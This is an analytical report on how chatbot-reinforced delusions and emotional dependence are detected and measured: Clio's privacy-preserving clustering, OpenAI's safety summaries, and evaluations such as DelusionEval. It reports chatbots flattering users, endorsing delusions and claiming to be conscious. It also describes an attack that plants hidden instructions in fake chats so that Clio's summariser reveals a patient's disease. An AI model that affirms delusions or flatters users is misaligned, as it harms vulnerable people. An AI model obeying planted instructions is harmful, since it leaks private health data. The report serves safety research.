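### How Clio works

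Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations. A small language model reads each one and summarises aspects of it, such as what the user wanted. The model must keep each summary to two sentences and leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw texts and about 1.5 per cent of the summaries.

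Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the summaries into groups, often thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number of groups secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic has not published the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 as an example. A larger model then reads 50 summaries from each remaining group and 50 from just outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Finally, an auditing model scores the descriptions for privacy, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and totals.

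Clio sorted 94 per cent of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad topic. Running it cost an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024. Its summaries went wrong mainly in long conversations on several topics, where they sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

### Three hundred ordinary conversations

Suppose a self-employed surveyor called Martin has 300 conversations with a chatbot over four months. (Martin is invented, but the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had about 250 conversations each on average.)

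| Conversations | What Martin writes about | Group they would probably join |
|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | Invoices and emails to clients | Business correspondence |
| 81–150 | A pattern he has noticed in prime numbers | Mathematics explanations |
| 151–210 | Whether numbers exist outside the mind | Philosophical and existential questions |
| 211–250 | Code to test his formula | Programming help |
| 251–285 | Letters to professors and a patent lawyer | Editing formal letters |
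| 286–300 | Little sleep, and dreams that confirm the formula | Dreams, consciousness and altered states |

The last group closely matches one that Clio found among Claude users. The philosophy group closely matches one from a public set of chats, where Clio put a question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" under deep philosophical questions, and then under a much broader heading about explaining concepts and solving problems.

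Each of Martin's 300 conversations is in a sensible group, and the total for each group is correct. But the groups don't show that one person wrote all 300, that he stopped invoicing clients after the eightieth, or that he went from asking a question about prime numbers to being certain of the answer. If he named his discovery the Martin constant, the name would link the last 220 conversations, but Clio's summaries leave out proper nouns.

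Sampling also hides the sequence. If Clio samples one conversation in 100, it will pick about three of Martin's. It has a one in 10,000 chance of picking both of any two given conversations, so even an analyst who could link accounts would be unlikely to see one stage lead to the next.

Clio is much better at detecting many accounts that do the same thing than one account, like Martin's, that does many different things. It once exposed a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the shared pattern made the accounts conspicuous.

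If he had stayed in one very long conversation, as some people in a spiral do, the whole story would have been in one transcript. A filter limited to conversations about mental health would still have missed how it began. Etienne Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5 per cent of the spirals his project has collected, almost 450 by June 2026, began with someone seeking therapy.

### Four obstacles

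Four separate things keep Martin out of sight, and protecting his privacy requires only some of them.

| Obstacle | Does privacy require it? |
|---|---|
| Analysing conversations, not people | No. A program can follow one account and release only totals |
| Suppressing small groups | Yes, for results that many people see. No, for restricted safety work |
| Counting only named categories | No |
| Deleting old conversations | Yes, when the user asks. Otherwise the company chooses the period |

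The "privacy restrictions" that limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts are Anthropic's policy for that kind of research, and protecting privacy does not require them. When the company uses Clio for safety investigations, it can trace results back to individual accounts. It also drops the minimum group size and the privacy audit, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

The minimum group size matters less if the sample is large. A harm that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, too few to form a group of 50. A sample of 10 million would contain about 100 cases and cost roughly $4,900 at Clio's 2024 prices. The cases would still need to resemble one another to be grouped together, because k-means assigns every conversation to some group and may spread unusual ones across larger groups.

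Clio can find topics that nobody named in advance, but the safety classifiers that run alongside it count only what their designers thought of. Even the general 1-to-5 scale Claude used to rate conversations for safety did not mention delusions, though it gave potential self-harm as an example. Adding a category would not expose anyone's conversations to more people.

Deletion hinders detection most when no classifier has scored the conversations for the problem in question. A company can delete a conversation and still keep its safety scores, and a 2024 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* allowed the company to keep them for seven years. But if no classifier was scoring conversations for delusional content in 2023, they could no longer be scored for it once the text was deleted.

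### What Anthropic found when it looked

Because the category was missing, Sharma and colleagues wrote their own. A small model first removed purely technical conversations from a sample of 1.5 million, all from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion would be rated severe. The researchers used Clio's grouping and summarising steps to find what the flagged conversations had in common.

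| What the study measured | Rate | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 1 in 2,100 | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 | 270 |

In one group of severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof of a conspiracy against the user, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". In another, it affirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. Some users who adopted such beliefs ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most of them expressed no regret. These summaries closely resemble the cases reporters had described, and the researchers produced them without publishing anyone's conversation.

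Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates how common this is among people seeking personal advice.

The rates are approximate. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and Martin might have had 300 conversations rated mild without appearing in the table. The researchers could see that someone had adopted a belief or regretted an action only if the person said so in the same conversation.

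The study appeared in January 2026, within weeks of the conversations it analysed, so privacy-preserving analysis can be fast. But Anthropic had described Clio 13 months earlier as a way to find "unknown unknowns", and had already used it to monitor the American election and the launch of a feature that let Claude operate a computer. When the study appeared, newspapers had been reporting chatbot-associated delusions for more than half a year. The study is good evidence that such analysis can confirm and measure a harm someone has already described, but not that it would have discovered this harm without earlier reports.

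Because retention was limited, the researchers could look for a trend only in conversations that users had rated. A monthly count of all conversations could have shown by the summer of 2025 whether the rise they found was real or came from a change in who left ratings.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described a way for ChatGPT to connect signs of risk across separate conversations. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note called a safety summary. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only if a later conversation raises a related concern. ChatGPT can then respond more carefully to a request that would look harmless on its own.

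In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the model that was then its default gave 39 per cent more safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm, and 52 per cent more in cases of harm to others. The company did not publish the starting rates, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 safe responses in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 90. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which is a little worrying because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind can affect later conversations.

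The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Starting with suicide is practical because a statement of intent is easier to recognise than a belief that is gradually becoming fixed. For Martin, a more workable note might record that he had made the same extraordinary claim in 40 conversations and had stopped sleeping. A note that he was "interested in prime numbers" would be useless, and a note that he was "becoming delusional" would be a diagnosis by a machine.

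OpenAI describes the notes as context for ChatGPT's replies, not as a way to count cases. But if OpenAI can carry a warning about suicide from one conversation to the next, it can hardly claim that privacy prevents it from connecting any conversations.

### Did privacy cause the delay?

There is a serious case that privacy protections delayed the discovery of chatbot-reinforced delusions and emotional dependence. Conversations about a person's mental state are effectively health data, and European law restricts the processing of health data more tightly than that of most other data. A program that flags a user as possibly psychotic also creates a new sensitive record that someone could steal or a court could demand.

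In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge had already ordered OpenAI to retain conversations it would otherwise have erased. The company had been preserving even deleted and temporary chats since mid-May 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, and users were angry when they found out.

Summaries can also leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, which they had filled with public chats and invented medical ones. They assumed an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker submits fake chats resembling the patient's, one fewer than the minimum group size, so that Clio keeps the group only if it includes the patient's chat. Instructions hidden in the fake chats direct the summarising model to reveal the patient's disease. The attack recovered the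 disease in up to 65 per cent of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often when there were many more chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, and its outside auditors later reported that they could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker.

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 is the main evidence against the view that privacy protections delayed discovery. Early that year, its investigators were already searching chat logs for fraud and other misuse, but not for distress. When it reported in October how many users were distressed, it released only percentages, which it could have done months earlier without changing its privacy rules or asking users for new permission. Deletion wasn't much of an obstacle either, because OpenAI kept saved chats unless users removed them.

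So privacy protections explain little of the time OpenAI itself took. Lawyers may have worried about inferring users' health, but nothing made public so far shows that this delayed the work.

Privacy explains more of the delay for people outside the companies. Psychiatrists and independent researchers could not search the logs, so they had to wait for patients to mention a chatbot or for users to donate their transcripts. But companies also had a competitive reason to keep outsiders away, since Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that usage data can reveal a company's user base to its competitors. In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that let outside researchers run studies through Clio, three years after Søren Dinesen Østergaard's editorial on chatbots and delusions went online.

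### Ways to look without reading

The most direct remedy is to count the users affected by each kind of harm. A program inside a restricted system could read each user's conversations in order and check whether the user keeps repeating a claim, is growing more certain and is spending more hours chatting. Only the number of users who met the definition would leave the system. Wrongly including someone in a count does less damage than wrongly intervening, since nobody contacts or bans that person as a result.

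Differential privacy can protect such a total with a mathematical guarantee. A program adds random noise to the result so that including or removing any one person barely changes what the program is likely to publish. For any two sets of users, D and D′, that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. For a count that includes each person at most once, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. With ε set to 1, that is between one and two people. If a company published weekly and divided the same ε across a year, the standard deviation would be about 74 people. Against the 560,000 people a week in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania, that is negligible. Fear of exposing individuals is therefore a poor reason to withhold large totals.

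Tamkin and colleagues point out that the guarantee is much harder to apply to written summaries. Annamalai and colleagues mention one system, URANIA, that offers formal privacy guarantees for summaries of chats. A company that publishes only protected totals can track harms it has already identified, but someone still has to look for others.

For locally run models, a check would have to run on the user's device. It could show Martin how often he had returned to his formula and suggest that he talk to a friend, without telling anyone else. He might well ignore it. Eugene Torres saw a warning, but his chatbot explained it away. The device could also send an anonymous tally, but a government or an employer could turn the same program into a surveillance tool by changing what it looked for.

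Donated transcripts avoid these problems because users choose to share them. They can preserve the whole sequence of exchanges, but they can't show how common chatbot-reinforced delusions or emotional dependence are.

Closer monitoring by companies makes it more likely that some people will stop confiding in chatbots. Each week, 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If fear of a human reader stopped one in 20 of them (an invented share) from confiding in the chatbot, 60,000 people a week would lose whatever encouragement to seek help it might have given. People who already thought someone was watching them would probably be among the first to switch to temporary chats or a local model, and they would then be missing from the counts too.

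Totals should deter fewer people than human review or referral to the police, but only if users know the difference and trust the company to respect it. A company could help by publishing what it counts and who can see individual results, and by keeping the staff who produce the totals separate from those who can ban accounts.

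## Safety tests and simulations of long conversations

Developers can also look for these harms without reading users' conversations, by writing the messages a deluded or dependent user might send and checking how the chatbot replies. Hardly anyone had done this for delusions before the summer of 2025. In *AI induced psychosis*, Hua (2025) looked for work on how different models respond to users with signs of psychosis and found nothing better than Spiral-Bench, a test then two weeks old. Spiral-Bench came out in August, about two months after the Times article on Eugene Torres. It uses one language model to play an overeager seeker who drifts into delusional ideas and another to grade the replies of the chatbot under test.

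### One prompt at a time

In the simplest kind of test, researchers send one message and grade one reply. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make to ChatGPT, covering odd beliefs, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with a control of similar length and style but no psychotic content. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they sent every prompt once to each of three versions of ChatGPT, each time in a new session. Clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

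| Version of ChatGPT | Odds of a worse rating, psychotic prompts against controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 times | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o (previous paid default) | 14.2 times | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 times | 18.4 to 112.8 |

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 43 for the free version, while Dolan's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) gives 26, which comes from an analysis of all three versions together. Neither odds ratio means that a bad reply was that many times more likely. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of the control prompts had received a poor reply, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58 per cent of the psychotic prompts did, nearly 12 times the share. The raters did not know which version had written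 a reply, but they could see the prompt, so they knew which users were meant to be ill.

The study is good evidence that ChatGPT often mishandled a psychotic statement from a stranger, but it can't show how ChatGPT would have responded to the same person in the third week of a conversation. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the results may understate the problem for this reason. Because the test prompts already contained psychotic statements, the study also can't detect whether a chatbot helps to produce such statements. Torres, for example, began by asking about simulation theory, a question that would have fitted better among the control prompts.

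The results appeared in March 2026, seven months after the testing. By then, OpenAI had updated how ChatGPT handles such conversations, only five weeks after the testing.

### How small risks add up

If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10 per cent over 100 replies and 63 per cent over 1,000. A test of 79 prompts would have only a 7.6 per cent chance of producing the failure at least once, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance. The 19 people in the Stanford transcript study received an average of more than 9,000 chatbot messages each, so at this rate they would have had about nine harmful replies each on average.

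One harmful reply in a thousand might do little damage, but a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, so one harmful reply can lead to others. Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk of a harmful reply is 0.1 per cent after a sound reply and 90 per cent after a harmful one. Over 1,000 replies, a user can expect about ten harmful ones, in runs that average ten. If the replies were independent, each with a 0.1 per cent risk, the user could expect one. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent in both cases, and a single-prompt test would give the same 0.1 per cent risk for both.

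Starting a new conversation would end such a run, unless persistent memory carried the belief over. An average can also overstate how many users see a harmful reply. If 0.1 per cent is the average over all users and a few of them receive most of the harmful replies, far fewer than 63 per cent will ever see one, but those few will see many. In real conversations, influence seems to fade as well as build up. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from people with delusional thinking to develop a model that allows for both.

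### What the developers tested

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the same conversation it could give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and still researching how to make them work across conversations.

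Two months later, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added two tests to the safety document OpenAI had published with the model. One covers emotional reliance, and the other covers users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. In both, a language model grades whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. Neither test existed when GPT-5 came out in August, five months after Sam Altman received the strange emails.

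| Test | Acceptable replies, version of 15 August | Acceptable replies, version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

This is a large improvement, but the tests exaggerate it. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly and almost any other version would have done somewhat better. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The addendum doesn't give the length of the test conversations or mention memory, so outsiders can't tell whether the October scores would hold after a few hundred messages.

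*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) says that in late 2025 Anthropic tracked encouragement of delusions in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a marked improvement on earlier models, while Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro concentrated on catastrophic risks. Anthropic had also described prefilling, in which testers give a model an existing conversation and have it write the next reply.

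### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* tests whether someone who is neither careless nor ill can be drawn into a delusional spiral. It simulates a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out giving each possibility a 50 per cent chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

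1. She states an opinion. If she is 60 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic, and reports or invents whichever fact best supports what she has just said. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
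4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, P(belief | reply) ∝ P(reply | belief) × P(belief), on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

With these numbers, each reply that points to the falsehood multiplies her odds in favor of it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reply that points to the truth divides them by 1.5. The table shows how her belief changes when the chatbot is always sycophantic. The right-hand columns give the chance, calculated from the four steps, that its next reply will also point to the falsehood.

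| Misleading replies so far, minus accurate ones | Her confidence in the falsehood | Next reply misleads, if the chatbot may invent facts | Next reply misleads, if it may only select true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 77% | 77% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 99% | 64% |

With an impartial chatbot, the chance would stay at 40 per cent whatever she believed, so she would nearly always return to the truth. With a sycophantic one, a few misleading replies early on, even if they came by chance, would make further ones more likely. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Very few did with an impartial chatbot (below 1 per cent, by calculation), but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply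 in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not end them. As the last column shows, once the user is more than about 71 per cent confident in the falsehood, most replies will strengthen her belief, because at least one of the two facts usually supports her and the chatbot can leave out the other. Assuming only two facts also makes the restriction look more effective. With ten to choose from, the chatbot could find a true one that supports her 99 per cent of the time, and the restriction would hardly help.

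Warning the user helped more. In another version of the model, the user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the user noticed the sycophancy and discounted it. Among warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts caused more spirals than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

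Some of the model's assumptions make spirals happen too easily. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and counts every reply as fresh evidence, although real chatbots repeat themselves. If 12 replies all rested on the same fact, she should end up 60 per cent sure of the belief, not 99. How likely she thought the belief was at the start matters even more. Someone who gave it one chance in a million would need a net 46 misleading replies to become 99 per cent sure, and would almost never voice the belief for the chatbot to endorse. The model therefore explains fairly well how someone who is undecided becomes convinced, but it does little to explain why a tired accountant would come to think he could fly.

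Other assumptions make spirals harder to produce in the model than in real conversations. The simulated user never loses sleep, falls in love with the chatbot or stops seeing her friends, and the chatbot does not become more sycophantic during the conversation. The model shows that sycophancy alone could produce a spiral, but not that it caused the real ones.

### The same question after 116 turns

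Nicholls and colleagues tested whether earlier conversation changes what real models write. In September 2025, a researcher role-played "Lee", a depressed, withdrawn man, in a long conversation with GPT-5. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that the world was a simulation he could edit, while the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious. In December, the team had five models continue the conversation from the beginning, from turn 50 or from the end. The team used 16 test messages from Lee, who proposed, for example, to stop his medication or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored each reply for risk and safety from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written it.

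| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at turn 50, then slipped to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50 |

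When asked about consciousness with no conversation history, GPT-4o replied that it was not conscious. After 116 turns, it replied, "I am becoming". A test without history would have made GPT-4o and Gemini look much safer than they were, and GPT-5.2 somewhat less safe. GPT-5.2 and Claude gave more warnings once the conversation contained evidence that Lee was ill. GPT-5.2 also apologised for earlier replies that GPT-5 had written.

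Gemini's replies show why it is hard to grade safety one message at a time. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, which is good advice, but told him they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A grader checking only for dangerous medical advice would have passed that reply.

The contrast between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also suggests that the problem was fixable. The transcript dates from just before OpenAI's October update, and three months later the company had a model that resisted the same story. But the study used only one invented user and nearly always one reply per model to each message. It tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, not the more flattering version of spring 2025. Its 116 turns, about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), are also a small fraction of Allan Brooks's million words.

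Early versions of ChatGPT could not have sustained a conversation of that length. Nicholls and colleagues note that the original version could process only about 3,000 words at once, so it could no longer use earlier material after a handful of exchanges. GPT-4o could process 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the original GPT-4. Single-prompt tests reflected the product reasonably well in 2022, but less well as developers enlarged the context window and added memory.

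### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic test so far, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses transcripts from people who were harmed, drawn from the same 391,562 messages as the Stanford transcript study. The researchers split the conversations into windows of up to 20 messages and chose those in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. This produced 677 conversation histories from 18 users, with 12,591 messages in all. Only 589 of the histories are distinct, because the same stretch of conversation can be used to test several behaviours, so some messages are counted more than once.

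After each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed the behaviour in question. The test then continued from the original transcript, so the tested model's own replies never became part of the history.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
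|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
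| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

These rates apply to the worst stretches of harmful conversations, so they don't describe ordinary use. The original chatbots' figures are high because the researchers selected stretches that showed the behaviour. This selection is probably the main reason GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored so much lower in the rerun. The original chatbots may also have used memory and hidden instructions that the test lacks.

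Newer and larger models did not always behave better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed anything but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a model can score low for bad behaviour and still be unsafe.

Given the same users and conversation histories, GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4o raised the risk and may have contributed to the wave of cases in 2025, which the dates of the cases alone could not establish. The evidence isn't conclusive because GPT-4o had written most of these histories and may have been continuing in its own style.

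Conversation length still affected GPT-5.4. Its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history. GPT-5.2, by contrast, became safer as Lee's story went on, but most of its improvement came in the first 50 turns of a script that grew steadily more alarming. The real transcripts run for hundreds of messages, many of them presumably mundane. A model may need some history to recognize that a user is in trouble, and then become less careful as the history grows. Claude's small decline between turns 50 and 116 is consistent with this.

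### Simulated users and machine judges

Most tests of long conversations use simulated users, and few of the conversations are very long. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), delusions emerge in turns 4 to 6 and harden by turn 9. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), conversations last 20 turns, and the simulated user was told to act out "the beginnings of mania" and not to "oversell it". A language model can follow such an instruction, but nobody has shown that it gives in, resists or falls silent at the points where a frightened person would. The study also compared developer interfaces (APIs), which researchers normally test, with the apps that people use. Results from one may not apply to the other, since an app can add memory and its own instructions.

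Replayed histories contain real users, but those users cannot respond to the tested model. If GPT-5.4 had written to them from the start, some conversations might have ended after ten messages, yet the test still has it answer the ninetieth. This makes the test harsh on cautious models. The test can also be too lenient, because the model does not write the earlier replies, through which it might have slowly led the user astray over a month. Removing personal details can also make the conversations look artificial. The software that replaced names produced the phrase "Angela Crane cruise" in one user's messages, and a model might take such errors as a sign that it is being tested.

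Using AI models as judges makes long tests affordable but less accurate. The main text of *DelusionEval* gives a kappa of 0.566 for agreement with human raters, but that figure is for the Gemini judge from the earlier study. GPT-5.1 scored 0.509 on the same kind of check. Errors of that size matter little when comparing a model that endorses delusions 62 per cent of the time with one that does so 1 per cent of the time, but they could easily reverse the order of two Claude models half a point apart. Nicholls and colleagues used human raters partly because earlier research had found that model judges overrate replies and miss failures that experts catch.

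Emotional dependence is harder to test than delusion, because a warm reply to a lonely person is not a mistake. At 116 turns in the Lee study, Claude had the highest warmth score and a high safety score. A grader reading single replies could not tell whether the warmth would help Lee accept the advice to call someone or give him a reason to stay in the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tries using a second model to read the whole conversation, decide whether the user shows emotional dependence or another distorted belief, and recommend how the chatbot should respond.

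Running DelusionEval on one model cost between $34 and $228, including the judge, so expense can't explain why nobody had such a test in 2024. The academics had no transcripts until users donated them in late 2025, but developers had them all along and could have replayed old conversations to each new model before release.

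## Trials and surveys of emotional use, loneliness and dependence

Researchers have to recruit people to study the effects of weeks of conversation with a chatbot, because a simulated user can't become lonely. OpenAI and MIT published the results of their joint randomised trial in March 2025, 27 months after the Replika paper had described emotional dependence on a chatbot. Sam Altman also began to receive strange emails that March.

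### The 981-person trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Seven of the eleven authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

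Neither the voice nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Unlike the voice and type of conversation, the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so its link to worse outcomes is a correlation.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an accompanying paper by the same team, reported that voice was associated with better well-being after adjusting for usage time. That adjustment weakens the comparison because participants decided how long to talk after they were assigned to voice or text, and the voice may have influenced their decision. Random assignment therefore no longer ensures that voice and text users with equal hours are alike. The trial's later abstract reports no significant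 effect of any condition.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without it. It could also have missed small effects. Each mode had about 327 people, and the smallest difference that two groups of that size have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

or somewhat less if the analysis uses people's starting scores. Participants sent and received a little over 300 messages each, about 11 a day. The 19 people in the Stanford transcript study averaged about 20,600, though over much longer periods.

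### What OpenAI saw in its own data

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use, without random assignment. A program labelled more than 3 million conversations without human review. It first checked each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and potential dependence. It checked for details, such as pet names, only when one of these broad themes applied.

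In an initial sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Much of this gap is probably due to who chooses voice and what they want from it, since people randomly assigned to a voice in the trial did not become significantly more dependent.

The study mainly compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the advanced voice feature on at least one day. Emotional labels were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. But in a survey with 4,076 replies, the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than meeting people, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. The survey may have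 missed many voice users because it appeared only on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

By March 2025, OpenAI had a program that could label possible dependence and follow individual accounts for months. Seven months later, it published its estimate of how many users showed heightened attachment. The program would have been much less useful for detecting delusions, because none of its five broad themes covered them.

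### Warm and cold versions of one chatbot

A larger trial tested whether a chatbot's manner creates attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They altered Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can modify, by adding a fixed "steering vector" v to its internal activity h:

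h′ = h + λv

When λ was positive, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the user. When λ was negative, it was formal and distant. In tests, the altered model barely changed its manner when users asked it to, whereas models given only written instructions changed a great deal.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 began the conversations. They randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ between −1 and 1. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study ran from April to June 2025.

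| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points higher out of 100 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 4.9 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 points higher |
| Emotional health | No difference (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |
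| Social health, including loneliness | 0.04 standard deviations better (−0.02 to 0.10) |

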